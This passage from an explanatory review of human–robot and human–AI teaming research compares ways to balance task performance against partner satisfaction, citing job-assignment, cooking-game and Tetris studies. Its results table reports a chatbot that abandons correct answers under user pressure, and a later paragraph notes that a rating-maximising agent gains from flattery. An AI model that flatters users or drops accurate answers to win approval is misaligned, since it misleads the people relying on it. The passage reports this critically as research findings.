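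Fixing the timetable before assigning workers can waste easy improvements. In one of the paper's example timetables, a batch could start up to 1,440 minutes (a full day) later without making the plan worse by the first program's standards, and moving it might give the job to someone who enjoys it. Ten industry experts rated the worker assignments 8.5 out of 10 on average, slightly above the timetables at 8.0. They were judging plans in simulated planning sessions, so their ratings don't measure how satisfied the workers would be.

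### Switching when the result is safe

The agent can also change its priorities during a game. Gao and colleagues used a threshold so that their agent helped its partner only when the team was doing well enough.

Suppose the cooks need 16 dishes per game and extra dishes are worth nothing. If the team works at average speed, the agent can play B for the first 40% of the game and C for the rest. This gives the same average as choosing B or C at random before each game, but the agent can switch to C sooner if the team gets ahead early, or stay with B to the end if things go badly. Choosing at random would leave the team short of 16 dishes in most games played with C.

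*Task Selection and Planning* (2022) applies a similar idea to leadership. Its robot takes or gives up the lead depending on how much the person wants to lead and how well the person and the team are performing. The paper tests the robot with simulated people who differ in accuracy and in their wish to lead, so it is still unclear whether real partners would welcome the changes. Someone who loses the lead after a few mistakes might well resent it.

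### Does the partner want to choose?

If partners can choose, no single exchange rate between score and satisfaction has to suit everybody. A cook who earns a bonus per dish might pick A, and one who is there to enjoy the cooking might pick C. McDonald and Gonzalez's participants liked having such settings about as much as an extra dish. But choosing takes effort that people don't always want to make.

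In *Decision-making authority, team efficiency and human worker satisfaction in mixed human–robot teams*, Gombolay, Gutierrez and colleagues (2015) had 24 people build a Lego model with a robot and a human assistant. The team had to fetch and assemble eight kits of parts, which made 16 jobs to divide. Each participant worked under three arrangements, in varying order, that differed in who assigned the jobs. The robot always decided the sequence of the jobs.

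| Who assigned the jobs | Planning | Assembly | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The participant | 315 s | 582 s | 897 s |
| The participant chose their own jobs and the robot assigned the rest | 108 s | 564 s | 672 s |
| The robot | 30 s | 520 s | 550 s |

Participants in a study by Gombolay and colleagues were most willing to work with the robot again when it assigned all the tasks, and least willing when they had to assign them all themselves. The researchers had expected people to prefer sharing the decision. Letting the robot assign everything was better for both speed and satisfaction, so the other two arrangements weren't on the Pareto front.

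Much of this may be dislike of writing out plans by hand. About four-fifths of the time saved was planning time, and participants had to write out their assignments without practice after being told to be quick. One called planning for three workers "a headache". McDonald and Gonzalez's participants only had to adjust two settings, each with three options. People seem to value control when it takes little effort, and some of the Lego builders suggested a low-effort form in which the robot assigns the jobs and a person can overrule it.

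The participants were also students and young professionals in a single 90-minute session, with no job at stake. One of them found "something soul-sucking about taking the thinking away" from workers, and people who do this work every day might be more likely to agree.

Speed and satisfaction also don't measure how well people know what their team is doing. *Computational design of mixed-initiative human–robot teaming that considers human factors* (Gombolay, Bair and colleagues, 2017) repeated the task with 20 new people, each under one of the three arrangements. Everyone had three minutes to study the plan beforehand. About 200 seconds into the work, an experimenter stopped it and asked what each team member was doing. Participants made an average of 2.1 mistakes if the robot had assigned everything, compared with 0.7 if they had chosen their own jobs. When asked to list everything the team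 had done so far, they made 7.9 mistakes if the robot had assigned the jobs and 3.4 if they had assigned them all. The groups were small, but the differences are large, and they matter if a person may have to take over. If the designer counts awareness as a third goal, the slower arrangements are back on the Pareto front.

The same paper suggests a way to please people without slowing the team down. In another experiment, the robot gave 18 people either jobs they preferred or jobs they didn't, and kept them either busy or idle for much of the time. The researchers chose plans that took about the same time. People rated the robot and the team higher when they got their preferred jobs, and also when they were busy. When they had both, they felt more strongly that the team had worked as fast as possible, although it hadn't been any faster, so a partner's impression of the team's speed is a poor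 substitute for timing it.

### What satisfaction has cost so far

The next table lists the main experiments that measured both a task result and some sign of satisfaction. A "small" loss is about a tenth of the task result, and a "large" loss is a fifth or more.

| Loss | What changed | Task result | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None measurable | Agent leaves its partner's targets alone (Mayer and colleagues) | Nearly equal team scores | 71% to 82% preferred it |
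| None measurable | Rewards for low effort and for following preferences (Sun and colleagues) | 56.3 against 56.8 on code, 26.6 against 25.5 on web research | Simulated users' preferences followed more often |
| None measurable | Larger minimum share of turns in Tetris (Claure and colleagues) | No significant difference | Weaker players' trust rose at a 33% share |
| None measurable | Guidance through movement instead of on screen (Nakahashi and Yamada) | No significant difference | People felt more initiative |
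| None measurable | Affective reward in a household game (*CollabBench*) | Little difference in steps | 15 people rated it higher |
| None measurable | Robot assigns all jobs, not the person (Gombolay and colleagues, 2015) | 39% less time | More willing to work with it again |
| Small | Agent helps with players' own goals (Gao and colleagues) | Wins fell from 52% to 46.7% and from 34% to 30% | Experience rose by 1.2 and 1.6 points out of 5 |
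| Small | Fair-Efficient job assignment (Chang and colleagues) | 11% fewer cookies | Fairness rose by 0.14 points out of 7 |
| Large | Fair job assignment (Chang and colleagues) | 22% fewer cookies | Fairness rose by 0.66 points out of 7 |
| Large | Partner's return added directly to the reward (Gao and colleagues) | Far fewer wins in simulation | Partner's own goals improved, no ratings |
| Large | Ordinary chatbot instead of one that puts accuracy first (Naveed and Fain) | 59.6% correct under pressure, against 81.9% | 4.41 against 3.76 out of 5 |

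The table probably understates the loss in task score that comes with higher satisfaction. A small experiment can miss a real loss, as the Tetris study could have, and researchers tend to test the versions they expect to work. Gao and colleagues, for example, had a version that rarely won and left it out of their test with people.

Most of the changes that raised satisfaction with little loss of task score removed an annoyance or improved communication, and left the team's way of doing the task much as it was. The changes that lowered the score more interfered with the work itself. The Fair algorithm gave people jobs they were worse at, the agent with the directly added reward followed its partner around, and the ordinary chatbot gave up correct answers under pressure. A designer should therefore look for annoyances to remove before trading task score for satisfaction.

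People may not see a small drop in win rate as bad play. In Gao and colleagues' test, the weaker players won slightly less often with the helpful agent than with the agent that had learned only to win, but they rated the helpful agent's behaviour as more reasonable (3.60 out of 5, compared with 2.03).

Most of these experiments compared two or three agents, which isn't enough to trace a Pareto front. In the kitchen, going from A to B loses one dish and gains 2.5 rating points, while going from B to C loses five dishes and gains half a point. Testing only A and B would not show that the next step gives up more dishes for a smaller gain in rating.

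### Which method suits which task?

A fixed weight makes sense when the designer can put a price on both task score and satisfaction. If a dish earns a restaurant £5 and a rating point saves it £20 per shift in staff turnover costs, λ is 4 and B is the right choice. A fixed weight is also the simplest method for early experiments, as long as the designer tries several values.

A minimum is better when one quantity has a natural standard, such as a contract for 18 dishes, and it is hard to say how much missing it should count. Under that contract, B is again the best choice because it has the higher rating of the two policies that meet the minimum. The minimum can instead be set on the rating, which helps when approval is easy to game. An agent that maximises the rating always gains from more flattery, but an agent that only has to reach a minimum gains nothing from flattery after reaching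 it.

Switching suits tasks with a pass mark or a deadline, where doing better than required adds little value. It doesn't suit a restaurant that can sell every extra dish. Letting the partner choose works best when partners differ, the controls are simple, and the partner bears the consequences of the choice.

The last condition fails when a mistake can hurt someone else. Suppose a diner has a nut allergy and the cook finds the agent's ingredient checks irritating. Neither the number of dishes nor the cook's rating measures the diner's health. With a fixed weight, a large enough gain in satisfaction would justify skipping the checks. A minimum on the average isn't strict enough either, since a kitchen that is safe 99.9% of the time still serves ten dangerous dishes in 10,000.

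Safety should take strict priority over score and satisfaction in such tasks, and the partner shouldn't be able to adjust it. Nasuta and colleagues treat medical restrictions this way. Their program removes every assignment for which a worker lacks medical clearance before it compares the rest. If nobody suitable is left, the slot stays empty until a human planner changes the shifts. The designer can then balance score and satisfaction among the safe options.

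Such a rule only covers dangers that the designer foresaw and the system can detect. A person has to notice the others and step in. Gombolay and colleagues recommend in their 2017 paper that people keep the main authority over decisions if they are likely to need to intervene, or if their reduced awareness could have serious consequences. In a dangerous task, people may therefore have to do planning that they would rather leave to the robot, and the team may be slower as a result.
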